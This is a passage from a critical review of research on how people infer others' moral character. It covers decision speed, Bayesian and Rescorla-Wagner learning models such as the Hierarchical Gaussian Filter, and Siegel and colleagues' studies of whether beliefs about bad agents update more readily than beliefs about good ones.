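where T is the average time an indifferent agent takes to decide. The first term favours agents who like the offer. The second counts against anyone with strong feelings about it in either direction, and it grows as the seconds pass.

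Suppose T is ten seconds. If the agent accepts £5 for 5 shocks after two seconds, the observer's average estimate of κ falls from 0.50 to 0.23, and the observer gives κ = 0.1 a 56% chance. If the agent takes twenty seconds to accept, the average falls only to 0.40. The observer then gives κ = 0.3 and κ = 0.5 a 44% chance each, and κ = 0.1 only 6%, because an agent who cared so little about the stranger would have taken the money sooner.

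People also infer a weaker preference from a slower choice. Gates and colleagues showed 415 participants videos of somebody choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. For each extra second, participants rated the person's preference for the chosen item about 2.9 points lower on a 50-point scale. About one participant in ten ignored the timing and always gave the highest rating.

In the next experiment, 478 people watched someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds, then predicted a choice between B and C. The choices alone did not show which of the two the person preferred, since the person had rejected both. Participants leaned towards C, the option that had been harder to reject, and gave it a 58% chance on average. When the person had picked both B and C over A, one quickly and one slowly, participants gave the quickly chosen item about a 65% chance. When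 the choices alone did show the order of preference, participants' predictions were more confident, at 72% to 75%.

Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, applied the idea to generosity. Sixteen people, the "dictators", made repeated choices between two ways of splitting points with a stranger. Forty-six observers then watched 12 choices by each dictator and estimated the split that person would like best. Observers always saw the two options. Depending on the condition, they also saw which one the dictator picked, how long the choice took, both or neither.

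If a dictator hesitates between keeping 40% and keeping 80%, their ideal is probably to keep about 60%. A fast decision means one option was much closer to the ideal, but an observer who cannot see the choice has to guess which. The table shows how closely the observers' final estimates matched the dictators' real preferences.

| What observers saw | Correlation with real preference |
|---|---|
| Neither choice nor speed | 0.13 (not significant) |
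| Speed only | 0.41 |
| Choice only | 0.84 |
| Choice and speed | 0.84 |

Observers can learn something about a person's generosity from decision speed alone, but they learn much more from choices, and in this study speed added nothing once the choices were visible. When observers saw only speed, they did clearly worse than a model that uses timing optimally. Bavard and colleagues suggest that the full calculation may be too demanding, or that people are unsure whether a given decision counts as fast. A simpler model fitted the observers better. In that model, a person who sees that a hidden choice was fast assumes it went the way they already expected. An observer who reasons like this may grow more confident in a mistaken first impression without real evidence.

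The experiment also used choices in which decision speed was likely to be informative. Bavard and colleagues selected each dictator's six fastest decisions and six slow ones in which the ideal split lay about midway between the options, and they excluded choices that did not fit the dictator's preference. People watching a colleague or a neighbour see choices that have not been selected in this way.

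### When speed misleads

Some people are slow to choose because they are careful. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, by Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), examines how differences in the way people balance gathering more information against deciding quickly affect pairs of people. It notes that faster decisions often have more influence on others, even though they may contain more errors. In the drift diffusion model, a careful person has a higher threshold, so a quick choice by that person suggests a strong preference, whereas a careless person may choose quickly with little preference.

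Gates and colleagues tested whether observers consider how careful a person is when inferring preferences from the speed of a decision. In three experiments with about 480 people each, participants inferred a stronger preference when the decider was described as cautious rather than careless, and also when the decision was fast. The model also predicts that speed should matter more for cautious deciders than for careless ones, but the evidence for this was weak. The effect was significant in a version with text messages (p = 0.04), but not with videos (p = 0.08) or written descriptions (p = 0.48). People may attribute stronger preferences to careful deciders in general without properly discounting a careless decider's speed.

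A very fast choice may reflect habit or bias rather than a strong preference, because an agent who leans towards one answer before seeing the offer needs little evidence to reach the threshold for choosing it.

Helping quickly is also not proof that someone is naturally kind. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* reports that selfish and prosocial choices took equally long once the analysis controlled for how strongly people preferred one option to the other. In the shock task, an agent with κ = 0.3 would quickly accept £19 for one shock and quickly refuse £1 for 19 shocks. Someone who saw only one of these choices might think the agent instinctively selfish or instinctively kind, depending on which one they saw.

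According to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, people in repeated games cooperated faster than they defected when those around them were cooperative, but defected faster when those around them were not. An observer who knew nothing about the other players could therefore mistake a quick defection in an uncooperative group for evidence of a selfish character.

Gates and colleagues point out that people know others judge them by how fast they decide, and act accordingly. For example, an agent who wants to seem caring can pause before taking the money. This weakens the case for using speed as a check on people who choose generously to look good. *Distinctive roles of mPFC subregions in forming impressions and guiding social interaction* makes that case, arguing that choices alone may not be enough because people often adjust their behaviour to what is socially desirable.

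Even honest hesitation can have more than one cause. If the deciders in Crockett's experiments slowed down because they were unsure how much a stranger would suffer, an observer who assumed that every slow choice was between two options the decider valued almost equally would misjudge the price they put on the stranger's pain.

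## Learning from many choices: prediction errors and uncertainty

An observer who sees a single choice can reweigh every possible value of κ. Over many choices, people may do something simpler, such as keeping one estimate and adjusting it after each choice. In Siegel and colleagues' task, participants predicted 50 choices by one agent and then 50 by the other, and found out after each prediction whether they were right. After every third choice, they rated the agent from "nasty" to "nice" and reported how uncertain they were about the rating. The learning models in this section are meant to reproduce the participants' predictions.

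### A fixed learning rate

The Rescorla-Wagner model keeps one estimate and corrects it by a constant fraction of each error:

v′ = v + α(u − v)

Here v is the observer's estimate of κ before the choice, and v′ is the estimate afterwards. The agent's choice, u, is 1 for the less harmful option and 0 for the more harmful one. The difference u − v is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1.

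With α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0.5, a less harmful choice produces an error of 0.5 and raises the estimate to 0.55. A second one produces an error of 0.45 and raises it to 0.595. The estimate is in effect a weighted average of the agent's choices, with recent ones counting most. The latest choice has a weight of 10%, and the choice ten places before it has a weight of about 3.5%.

The observer moves the estimate by the same fraction of the prediction error after the fiftieth choice as after the first, despite having far more evidence by then.

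### A learning rate that depends on uncertainty

*Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* gives the simplest Bayesian alternative, in which someone estimates an unknown quantity from noisy measurements and both the belief and the noise follow normal distributions. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a confident belief has high precision. Each measurement adds its precision to the belief's, and the learning rate is the measurement's precision divided by this total. If the belief starts out four times as precise as a measurement, the first measurement moves it a fifth of the way toward the measured value, the second a sixth and the third a seventh.

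The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter (HGF) extends this idea to quantities that may change over time and that the observer cannot measure directly. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* compares the HGF's updates with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Both multiply a prediction error by a learning rate, but in the HGF that rate is a ratio of precisions and changes from trial to trial.

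Siegel and colleagues used a reduced version whose two levels are the agent's κ and the choice that depends on it. The observer's belief is a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ, over the logit of κ, ln(κ/(1 − κ)). The model uses the logit because it can take any value, as a bell curve requires, while κ must stay between 0 and 1. Since κ/(1 − κ) is also the agent's indifference price per shock, the observer in effect holds a belief about the logarithm of that price.

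Four equations describe what happens when the agent makes a choice:

κ̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ))

δ = u − κ̂

1/σ′ = 1/(σ + exp(ω)) + κ̂(1 − κ̂)

μ′ = μ + σ′δ

The first equation turns the mean of the belief back into an estimate of κ, written κ̂. The second gives the prediction error, δ. The third updates the variance from σ to σ′. Before each choice, the model adds exp(ω) to the old variance to allow for drift in the agent's κ since the last choice. The choice then adds κ̂(1 − κ̂) to the precision, which is largest, at 0.25, when κ̂ is 0.5. The last equation moves the mean by the new variance times the prediction error, so σ′ acts as the learning rate.

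Suppose ω = −4, so drift adds exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 to the variance. Suppose also that the observer's estimate of κ is 0.5, so μ = 0, and that the agent chooses the less harmful option, so δ = 0.5. The table compares an unsure observer with a more confident one.

| | Unsure observer | More confident observer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before the choice (σ) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Variance after drift | 0.518 | 0.118 |
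| Variance after the choice (σ′) | 0.459 | 0.115 |
| New mean (μ′) | 0.229 | 0.057 |
| New estimate of κ | 0.557 | 0.514 |

Both observers saw the same choice and made the same error, but the unsure one moved four times as far. (The confident observer's variance went up slightly, because drift added more uncertainty than one choice removed.)

To predict the next choice, the observer substitutes the new estimate for κ in the utility equation and the choice rule. Here β describes how reliably the observer's predictions follow V, not how consistent the agent is. If β is 1 and the next offer is £5 for 5 shocks, both observers would have predicted a 50% chance of acceptance before the update. After it, the unsure observer predicts a 36% chance and the confident one 46%.

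This prediction depends only on the observer's central estimate of κ. Two observers who estimate κ at 0.6 expect the same choice with the same confidence, even if one is nearly certain about κ and the other is guessing. An exact Bayesian observer would average over all plausible values of κ and would usually predict less confidently when unsure. In the reduced HGF, σ affects behaviour only by changing how far the estimate moves after each observed choice, so researchers have to infer σ from changes in a participant's predictions.

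*TAPAS* describes the software package that Siegel and colleagues used. It separates a perceptual model, which updates the observer's belief, from an observation model, which turns that belief into a response. The researcher sees only the responses and infers the belief from them, much as the participant infers the agent's κ from the agent's choices.

### Uncertainty and volatility

Belief uncertainty, σ, changes with every choice, while belief volatility, ω, is a single number for each observer and agent. Siegel and colleagues estimated one ω and one β from each participant's predictions about each agent. They fixed every starting belief at κ = 0.5 with a variance of 0.35, so if a participant initially expected a kinder or crueller agent, the model could account for this only through its estimates of ω and β.

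The two quantities are linked because drift keeps adding uncertainty while choices keep removing it. Without drift, an observer who started with a variance of 0.35 would reach about 0.07 after 50 choices and would hardly respond to the next one. For an agent whose κ seems to be 0.3 or 0.7, the variance levels off near 0.29 when ω = −4 and near 0.36 when ω = −3.5. This agrees with Siegel and colleagues' statement that lowering ω from −3.5 to −4 cuts the average variance by about 20%.

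These figures also imply that the learning rate changes less than the theory might suggest. With ω = −4, the estimate of κ moves by about 8% of the prediction error at the start of the task and about 6% at the end. Siegel and colleagues report a converted measure of uncertainty, κ̂(1 − κ̂)σ, which approximately equals this fraction. Its averages ranged from about 0.05 to 0.08 across studies and agents. For typical participants, the HGF therefore behaves rather like a model with a low, nearly constant learning rate.

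ω describes the observer's model of the agent, not the agent. In most of the studies κ never changed, so any drift existed only in that model. A high ω could mean that the participant thought the agent might be changing, forgot earlier choices, or gave too much weight to the latest one for some other reason, and the equations do not distinguish between these explanations.

Separating ω from β is also difficult, because an observer who often revises a belief and one who answers carelessly both make variable predictions. Siegel and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two parameters across studies. Within single studies, however, the correlations were sometimes sizeable and had opposite signs, from 0.32 in one study to −0.51 in another for the good agent. A difference in ω is more convincing when participants' own reports are consistent with it.

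In the second study, which had 163 participants, higher values of the converted σ went with higher self-reported uncertainty for both agents. However, both measures tend to fall as the task goes on, and that alone could produce a relationship.

### Matched offers and an ideal observer

To match the evidence about the two agents, Siegel and colleagues gave each offer its own κ, the value at which an agent would be indifferent to the offer. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* explains that this puts agents and offers on the same scale. An agent who chooses with perfect consistency accepts every offer whose κ is above the agent's own and refuses every offer whose κ is below it.

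They drew 24 offers from a bell curve centred on the good agent's κ of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and paired each with an offer at 1 − κ. For example, an offer at 0.8, or £4 per shock, was paired with one at 0.2, or 25p per shock. The first is just above the good agent's price, so the good agent's acceptance narrows down its κ. The second is just below the bad agent's price, so the bad agent's refusal narrows down its κ equally well. Two offers at 0.5, one at the start and one at the end, brought the total to 50. Both agents faced the same offers in the same order.

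The order of choices can still matter, because a revealing choice shifts the observer's beliefs more while the observer is unsure. Siegel and colleagues therefore generated 100 sequences and simulated an ideal Bayesian observer on each. They kept the two sequences on which this observer's σ and ω differed least between the agents.

The ideal observer is an HGF whose parameters come from the agent's choices, without using any participant's predictions. *Localizing hierarchical prediction errors and precisions during an oddball task with volatility* used the same approach for people who listened to tones without responding, and chose the parameters that made the sequence of tones least surprising overall. In Siegel and colleagues' studies, the ideal observer's ω differed by at most 0.05 between the two agents. The observer's estimates of both agents were also less uncertain than those of participants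 in the second study.

"Ideal" here means ideal within the HGF. The baseline can show that people fall short of the best performance this model allows, but a different model might make better use of the same choices.

### The missing offer

The equation that links κ to the agent's choices in the learning model is surprisingly simple. Siegel and colleagues' supplement gives the probability of the more harmful choice as

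P(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

where x is the logit of κ. The right-hand side is just κ. Read literally, this means that an agent with κ = 0.7 harms the receiver 70% of the time, whatever the offer.

The coding direction given in the supplement must be a slip or an omission. The supplement codes a harmful choice as 1 and mentions no recoding. With that coding, the bad agent's harmful choices would have raised the estimate of κ. But the published estimates ended near 0.3 for the bad agent and 0.7 for the good one, so the coding was presumably reversed at some point during the analysis. The equations earlier in this section use the reversed coding.

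The belief update also omits the offer, a more serious problem that reversing the code does not fix. Δm and Δs enter only when the observer predicts the next choice. The table compares the update with exact inversion of the choice rule, using the five equally likely values of κ and the β of 1 from the earlier worked example. Both observers start with an estimate of 0.50. The HGF observer has ω = −4 and starts with Siegel and colleagues' variance of 0.35.

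| First choice the observer sees | Estimate from exact inversion | Estimate from the reduced HGF |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses £19 for 1 shock | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Refuses £1 for 19 shocks | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Accepts £19 for 1 shock | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Accepts £1 for 19 shocks | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The HGF treats the two refusals as the same event, although only the first is strong evidence of harm aversion.

The model's "prediction error" therefore differs from the error in the participant's prediction. A participant who estimates κ at 0.7 will be almost certain that the agent will refuse £1 for 19 shocks, so the refusal should hardly surprise them. Yet the model computes an error of 0.3 and raises the estimate of κ.

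The code might do something that the printed equations leave out. Checking it would settle the matter, and Siegel and colleagues offer it on request. But their supplement names the package's settings for binary inputs. *Atypical prediction error learning is associated with prodromal symptoms* uses such inputs, coding an ordinary tone as 0 and an unusual one as 1. This coding loses little information when all the unusual tones are alike, but offers in the shock task vary greatly in what they reveal.

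Siegel points out in the thesis that someone who knows an agent took £5 for 5 extra shocks can confidently predict that the agent would take £6 for 5, but should be less sure about £4. That reasoning guided the choice of offers, but it isn't in the equations for learning from them.

The omission weakens one piece of evidence that participants learned the agents' values accurately. Siegel cites the final estimates, which were close to the true values of 0.3 and 0.7. But the model computes these estimates from the agent's choices and ω alone. Given the offers used, the good agent refuses about 38 times out of 50 and the bad agent about 12 times. A model observer who assumed no drift would finish near 0.7 for the good agent and 0.3 for the bad one, and so would observers with a wide range of other ω values. Participants' own character ratings are better evidence. In the laboratory study, they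 ended at 79 out of 100 for the good agent and 43 for the bad one.

Comparisons between the two agents are safer, because every offer at κ has a partner at 1 − κ and an exact observer would also receive nearly equal evidence about both agents. Conclusions about how efficiently people learn are less certain, because the fitted HGF does not show how close participants came to what an exact observer could learn. When agents never err, as in the first two studies, an observer who knew this could treat each acceptance as an upper bound on κ and each refusal as a lower bound. By the end of the task, the two bounds would be only about 0.03 apart.

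### What the HGF beat

Siegel and colleagues compared the HGF with two Rescorla-Wagner models, one with a single learning rate and one with separate rates for positive and negative outcomes. They scored each model by its log evidence, which rewards accurate predictions and penalises unnecessary flexibility.

In the laboratory study, the HGF's advantage over the single-rate model averaged about five log units per person, which is strong evidence. Pooling 1,419 sets of predictions from all the studies, Siegel and colleagues obtained an exceedance probability of practically 1 for the HGF. This is the probability that the HGF best describes more people than any other model compared. This result doesn't mean that the HGF describes everyone, or that it would outperform a model that wasn't compared.

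The third study was an exception to the pooled result. Siegel and colleagues made its agents noisier by lowering their β from 100 to 1.5, and the model with two learning rates beat the HGF by 192 log units. Real people do not choose with perfect consistency, so this setting is arguably closer to everyday life than the others.

More than two fifths of the HGF's total advantage over the single-rate model came from non-moral trials, in which participants predicted whether a basketball player would score a given number of points in a given time. The HGF may describe well how people learn from repeated yes-or-no outcomes in general, in which case it would be useful for moral inference but not specific to it.

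To see how well the model reproduced individual predictions, Siegel and colleagues simulated 100 sequences from each participant's fitted parameters. The simulations matched about 87% of real predictions in the laboratory and between 67% and 79% in the online studies; guessing would match half. Because they fitted the model to these same predictions, the figures don't show how well it would predict new ones. They had also excluded people whose accuracy was below chance for either agent, which removed one of 39 people in the laboratory and 87 of 253 in the second study.

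They also tested whether the Rescorla-Wagner models could explain their finding that ω was higher for the bad agent. They simulated 1,000 participants who followed those models and fitted the HGF to the simulated predictions. In these fits, ω was slightly higher for the good agent, so neither simple model would have produced the original pattern.

All this is good evidence against the two rival models, but it does less to explain why the HGF outperformed them. The HGF differs from them both in tracking uncertainty and in updating the logit of κ. At typical fitted values its learning rate is almost constant, so some of its advantage may come from the change of scale. A Rescorla-Wagner model on the logit scale would test this, but Siegel and colleagues did not include one. They also left out an observer who inverts the choice rule exactly and one who simply remembers the lowest price the agent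 has accepted. If people do attend to the offers, all three models in the comparison may share a fault that ranking them would not reveal.

A later model, from Story, Smith and colleagues (2023) in *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, does take the offers into account. It assumes that observers invert the agent's choice rule and can also put someone in an extreme "good" or "bad" category. The researchers fitted this model and an HGF to character ratings from 145 people, including 43 diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, who had done Siegel's task in an earlier study. Their model fitted better by an average of 12.6 points per person on the Bayesian information criterion, another score that penalises extra parameters. A difference of more than 10 usually counts as very strong evidence.

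This shows that a better account than the HGF was possible, even though the HGF had outperformed two simple models. It doesn't show that attention to the offers made the difference, because the model also has categories that the HGF lacks. In addition, Story and colleagues fitted ratings of niceness, whereas Siegel had used the HGF to explain predictions of choices.

### Averages against Bayes' rule

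Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, tested Bayesian updating against an older idea, that people form an impression by averaging what they know. The two accounts can predict opposite changes in an impression. Suppose someone reads that a man rescued a child and then that he held a door open. If they average the two acts, they may now think slightly less of him, because holding a door is less impressive than the rescue. Under Bayes' rule, their opinion of him should rise slightly, provided that good people hold doors more often than others do.

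Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal first asked separate groups how many people out of 100 would perform various acts, and how many virtuous, vicious or boring people would. These answers supplied the probabilities for the models. In the first main study, 187 participants read about seven acts by a fictitious student called Andrew and, after each one, rated how good, bad or boring a person he was. The acts either fitted the trait being rated or were irrelevant to it. In the second study, 149 participants read about eight acts, some of which contradicted the trait, and rated only goodness or badness.

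The Bayesian models included a plain version and versions that exaggerated high probabilities of virtue, of vice or of both. The averaging models weighted all the acts equally or gave extra weight to the first, the last or both. A random model was the baseline. The table gives the best of the other models in each condition and its typical error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Best model other than random | Its error | Random model's error |
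|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, pooled | Plain Bayesian | 0.320 | 0.323 |
| Study 1, good person | Equal average | 0.306 | 0.320 |
| Study 1, bad person | Average favouring first and last acts | 0.314 | 0.324 |
| Study 1, boring person | Average favouring first act | 0.304 | 0.322 |
| Study 2, pooled | Bayesian exaggerating vice | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Study 2, good person | Bayesian exaggerating virtue | 0.325 | 0.318 |
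| Study 2, bad person | Average favouring first and last acts | 0.315 | 0.342 |

A Bayesian model performed best whenever Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal pooled the conditions, but an averaging model performed best in four of the five conditions analysed separately. In the other condition, where participants in the second study judged whether someone was good, the random model performed best. In the same study's condition about bad people, the averaging model was only slightly ahead of a Bayesian model.

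The size of the errors is more informative than the ranking of the models. An error of 0.32 means that the models typically missed a rating by about a third of the scale. In the first study's pooled data, the plain Bayesian model's error was 0.003 lower than the random model's, or a third of a point out of 100. The Bayes factor in its favour was 120, which normally counts as strong evidence. But with about 1,300 ratings, researchers can be fairly confident that one model is better even if the improvement is too small to matter. Every analysis also adjusted for the condition and for how many acts the participant had read, which improved the random model's predictions.

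Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people switch methods, averaging when the evidence is consistent and doing the more laborious Bayesian calculation when it is mixed and they are looking for virtue. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and ask others to replicate it. The models explained so little that it seems too early to conclude that people switch at all.

These results also do not directly contradict the HGF, which was not among the models tested. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal used written descriptions and took the probabilities for their models from other people's average answers. A participant who followed Bayes' rule perfectly but had unusual beliefs about how often bad people return lost wallets would therefore have looked like a poor Bayesian. In the shock task, the experimenters at least know the rule that generated the agent's choices.

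## Do beliefs about bad people change more easily?

Siegel and colleagues designed the shock task to test whether people learn about bad and good agents in the same way when both agents' choices are equally informative. They expected people to be less certain about a bad agent's character than about a good agent's, and therefore to revise their beliefs about the bad agent faster. Older research on impressions gave some reason to think that a bad reputation would instead be hard to lose, since bad deeds change people's opinions more than good deeds do.

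Most of the eight studies used the basic task, in which participants predicted 50 choices by each agent (κ = 0.3 and κ = 0.7). A higher belief volatility (ω) means that a participant's belief changed more from one choice to the next. Participants also rated their uncertainty from 0 (very certain) to 100 (very uncertain).

| Study | People | ω, bad agent | ω, good agent | Uncertainty, bad agent | Uncertainty, good agent |
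|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 38 | −3.78 | −4.21 | 28.6 | 20.6 |
| 2: online, with trust game | 163 | −3.41 | −3.88 | 33.1 | 24.1 |
| 3: noisy agents | 135 | −3.47 | −3.97 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| 4: shocks | 109 | −4.39 | −4.71 | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| 4: basketball (weak and strong player) | 111 | −4.73 | −4.66 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| 5: shocks | 189 | −4.12 | −4.43 | 27.9 | 24.2 |
| 5: basketball, same agents | 189 | −4.22 | −4.33 | 28.9 | 27.3 |
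| 6: before the agent changed | 364 | −3.56 | −3.93 | 33.6 | 27.9 |
| 7: different rating labels | 116 | −4.30 | −4.61 | 29.2 | 24.6 |

Study 8 had no agents to learn about. It asked people what they expected of others.

### A modest but consistent difference

By the end of Study 1, the model put participants' estimates of κ at 0.33 for the bad agent and 0.68 for the good one. Participants' ω differed by 0.43 between the two agents. The agents' choices can hardly explain this difference, because the ideal Bayesian observer's ω differed by only about 0.015.

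Since ω is a logarithm, a difference of 0.43 means that the model added about 54% more variance to beliefs about the bad agent before each choice. The effect on learning was smaller. The estimate of κ moved by about 6.0% of each prediction error for the bad agent and 5.4% for the good one. In each of the seven studies with shocks, this learning rate was 11% to 23% higher for the bad agent.

In Study 2, participants also played a trust game with each agent. They received ten cents and could entrust any part of it to the agent. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the good agent always returned 50% of the total and the bad agent 20%, so each cent entrusted brought back 1.5 cents from the good agent and 0.6 from the bad one. Participants did not know these shares, but on average they entrusted 7.7 cents to the good agent and 3.8 to the bad one. (These averages come from the supplement;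 the main text gives those from Study 3.) Participants evidently took an agent's price for shocks as a sign of how that agent would handle their money.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the HGF. In Study 2, people's ratings of the bad agent changed by 9.8 points on average from one rating to the next, compared with 7.9 points for the good agent. In Studies 1 and 3, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. It was clear when Siegel and colleagues pooled the studies in which each person rated both agents.

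The asymmetry also appeared in Study 3, where the agents' behaviour was noisier, although the HGF was not the best-fitting model there. The same pattern appeared in Study 7, which used a scale from "bad" to "good" instead of "nasty" to "nice".

### Bad people or bad scores?

People might be less sure about anyone who does poorly on a trait, whether or not the trait is moral. To test this, Siegel and colleagues randomly assigned participants in Study 4 to learn about either morality or basketball. In the morality group, people predicted whether an agent would accept money for shocks, and a refusal now meant no money and no shocks. The basketball group saw the same numbers as points and minutes, so an offer of $15.50 for 4 shocks became an attempt to score 4 points in 15.5 minutes. An ideal observer would have learned equally well about all four agents.

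Beliefs about the bad agent were again more volatile than beliefs about the good one, but volatility did not differ significantly between the weak and the strong basketball player. Siegel and colleagues had picked basketball because it seemed unrelated to character. In a pilot study, 97 people rated an agent who charged $23.40 for ten shocks as much more moral than one who charged $4.30, but about as athletic.

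Study 5 combined the two tasks. Each agent made 60 choices about shocks and had 40 attempts at basketball, and the good and bad agents were almost equally skilled. People's beliefs about the bad agent's basketball skill were also slightly more volatile, with a difference in ω of 0.10, about a third of the difference for shocks. Siegel and colleagues conclude that inferring that someone is bad itself makes beliefs about them more volatile, since the two agents' basketball results gave people no reason to learn about them differently.

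Participants also rated the bad agent's skill lower, at 43 out of 100 compared with 51 for the good agent. This is a halo effect, in which an opinion about one trait affects opinions about another. Siegel and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the difference in volatility, because people in Study 4 had learned similarly about players whose skill differed far more.

### Threat, uncertainty and forgiveness

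Siegel and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to threat. They cite evidence that threatening social stimuli increase arousal, and that arousal makes people less certain of what they have learned, even in non-social tasks. Observers may therefore be less certain about someone who seems willing to hurt others for money. A Bayesian learner gives new evidence more weight when uncertain, so the bad impression stays open to revision.

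Bad impressions that change easily could be useful because decent people sometimes do bad things, by mistake or on a bad day, and an observer who gave up on them immediately would lose good relationships. The same problem arises in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. Evolutionary models show that when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, strategies that occasionally cooperate after a betrayal outcompete those that never cooperate again. A changeable bad impression might produce similar generosity, since it would improve quickly once the other person behaved better.

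The eight studies provide evidence for the uncertainty but not for its cause. Siegel and colleagues did not vary how threatening an agent was while keeping the agent's choices the same, and they say this experiment is still needed. The agents also could not shock the participants, who were watching them hurt somebody else.

### When the agent changes

Only Study 6, which Siegel and colleagues preregistered, directly tested whether people forgive. Each of 364 participants watched one agent make 30 choices that fitted a κ of either 0.3 or 0.7. For the last six choices, κ rose or fell by 0.2, and the agent did the opposite of what it would have done before. The researchers measured the difference between the average of the last three character ratings and the average of the three before the change.

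As predicted, ratings of bad agents moved more than ratings of good ones, by 19.0 points compared with 14.9. But the direction of the change made a much larger difference. Ratings moved by 22.1 points when the agent got worse and by only 11.5 when the agent improved. The difference between good and bad agents also depended on which way they changed (interaction F(1,360) = 6.80, p = 0.009).

Siegel and colleagues show the averages of the four groups only in a chart. Assuming that the groups were about equal in size, the published means and test statistics imply roughly these values:

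| Change in the agent | κ before and after | Approximate change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agent improves | 0.3 to 0.5 | 16 points |
| Good agent worsens | 0.7 to 0.5 | 22 points |
| Good agent improves | 0.7 to 0.9 | 7 points |
| Bad agent worsens | 0.3 to 0.1 | 22 points |

The fairest test of forgiveness compares the bad agent who improved with the good agent who got worse. Both changed by the same amount and ended at κ = 0.5, but people lowered their opinion of the good agent by about 22 points and raised their opinion of the bad agent by only about 16.

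Ratings of bad agents moved more overall almost entirely because the rating of the good agent who improved rose by only about 7 points. That agent's price per shock rose from $2.33 to $9.00, the largest change in dollars among the four agents. Good agents finished the other studies with ratings between about 74 and 81 out of 100, so the improving agent's rating probably had little room to rise, which may partly explain the overall difference.

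Siegel and colleagues note that their model predicted only that ratings of bad agents would change more, in either direction. They suggest that a good agent who starts behaving badly becomes a threat, which makes people uncertain and speeds up their learning. Participants reported more uncertainty when a good agent got worse, and those whose uncertainty rose more also changed their ratings more (a correlation of 0.42).

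This explanation came after the result, and the correlation could have another cause, since anyone whose opinion of a person has just fallen sharply has good reason to feel less certain. A bad agent who gets even worse should also seem more threatening, but participants' uncertainty about that agent, which was already high, did not change significantly. Study 6 shows that a bad agent's rating can recover a good deal after six better choices, but not that bad impressions are easier to change than good ones.

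### What people rate and what they do

A trust-game experiment suggests that the answer also depends on whether researchers measure people's opinions or their behaviour. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2021), 36 adults and 36 adolescents played 72 rounds with two partners. In each round, a player could keep 5 yuan or give it to a partner, who received 15 yuan and either returned half or kept everything. At first, one partner returned money 70% of the time and the other 30%. Halfway through, both changed to 50%.

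Players gave money more often to the partner who had improved, by 14 percentage points among adults and 16 among adolescents. They gave about as often as before to the partner who had become less reliable. The fitted learning rate was also higher for the partner who had started badly, as Siegel and colleagues would expect. But ratings of trustworthiness changed more for the partner who had started well, falling from 5.8 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, while the other partner's rose only from 3.6 to 4.0.

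Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a sensible strategy, because cooperation is profitable. But it was not profitable in their game after the change, because a partner who returns 7.5 yuan half the time gives back 3.75 on average, less than the 5 a player could have kept. Habit or reluctance to confront a former ally might explain the continued giving equally well.

The game tests the shock findings only loosely. Its partners were unreliable towards the player rather than cruel to a third person. Players also saw how a partner responded only when they gave that partner money, so they usually saw less of the partner they distrusted. Observers in the shock task saw every choice, whatever they predicted.

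### An agent of middling character

The bad agent behaves much like an average volunteer, and participants' final ratings usually put the agent only somewhat below the middle of the scale. People may feel unsure about such a rating even if they feel no threat. The results of Study 4 fit this possibility surprisingly well:

| Agent | Average final rating | Distance from 50 | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
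| Bad agent | 36 | 14 | 29.3 |
| Good agent | 77 | 27 | 24.2 |
| Strong player | 79 | 29 | 20.7 |
| Weak player | 15 | 35 | 18.5 |

The further an agent's rating was from the middle, the more certain people were. This could explain why there was no asymmetry in basketball, since the weak player was plainly weak, whereas the bad agent was only rather nasty. A middle rating also leaves room to move in both directions, which might help explain why people's ratings of the bad agent changed more from one to the next.

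This cannot be the whole explanation. ω showed the asymmetry too, and the model estimates it from people's predictions, which have no middle rating. In Study 5, people were also slightly less certain about the bad agent's basketball ability than about the good agent's, although the good agent's rating was closer to 50. Still, the two agents were matched for how much their choices reveal but not for how clear an impression they make. An agent with a κ of 0.1 would have matched the good one better in that second respect.

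### Objections and replies

Siegel and colleagues excluded people who predicted worse than chance, including 87 of 253 in Study 2. (That should leave 166 people, but they report 163.) The exclusions could bias the results, because a person who never revised a first impression would probably fail this test for one of the agents, so the rule removes some of the people with the most rigid beliefs. It also keeps some people who were not trying, since a participant who guessed every time would have about a 31% chance of passing for both agents. The researchers repeated their main comparisons with everyone included and report a similar pattern, which answers most of this objection.

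The asymmetry is also unlikely to be an artefact of fitting the HGF to people who learn in a simpler way. Fitting it to simulated Rescorla-Wagner learners produced a slightly higher ω for the good agent than for the bad one (−4.15 compared with −4.25, in the version with one learning rate).

Study 8 provides fairly good evidence that people do not, on average, expect others to behave like the good agent. This counts against the idea that people are surprised by bad behaviour because they expect others to be good. In the study, 30 people predicted what most others would choose in the shock task, and their answers implied an average κ of 0.445, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.53. The average did not differ significantly from 0.5, the midpoint between the two agents, though with only 30 people the study could have missed a modest lean in either direction.

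Other results support the same conclusion. In Study 6, the researchers told everyone beforehand that people required $1 per shock on average, which corresponds to κ = 0.5, and beliefs about the bad agent were still more volatile. In the studies that asked participants to rate the agents in advance, those who expected nicer agents did not reliably show a larger asymmetry, and in Study 2 they showed a slightly smaller one (a correlation of −0.18). These results do not rule out a less obvious expectation that an average would hide.

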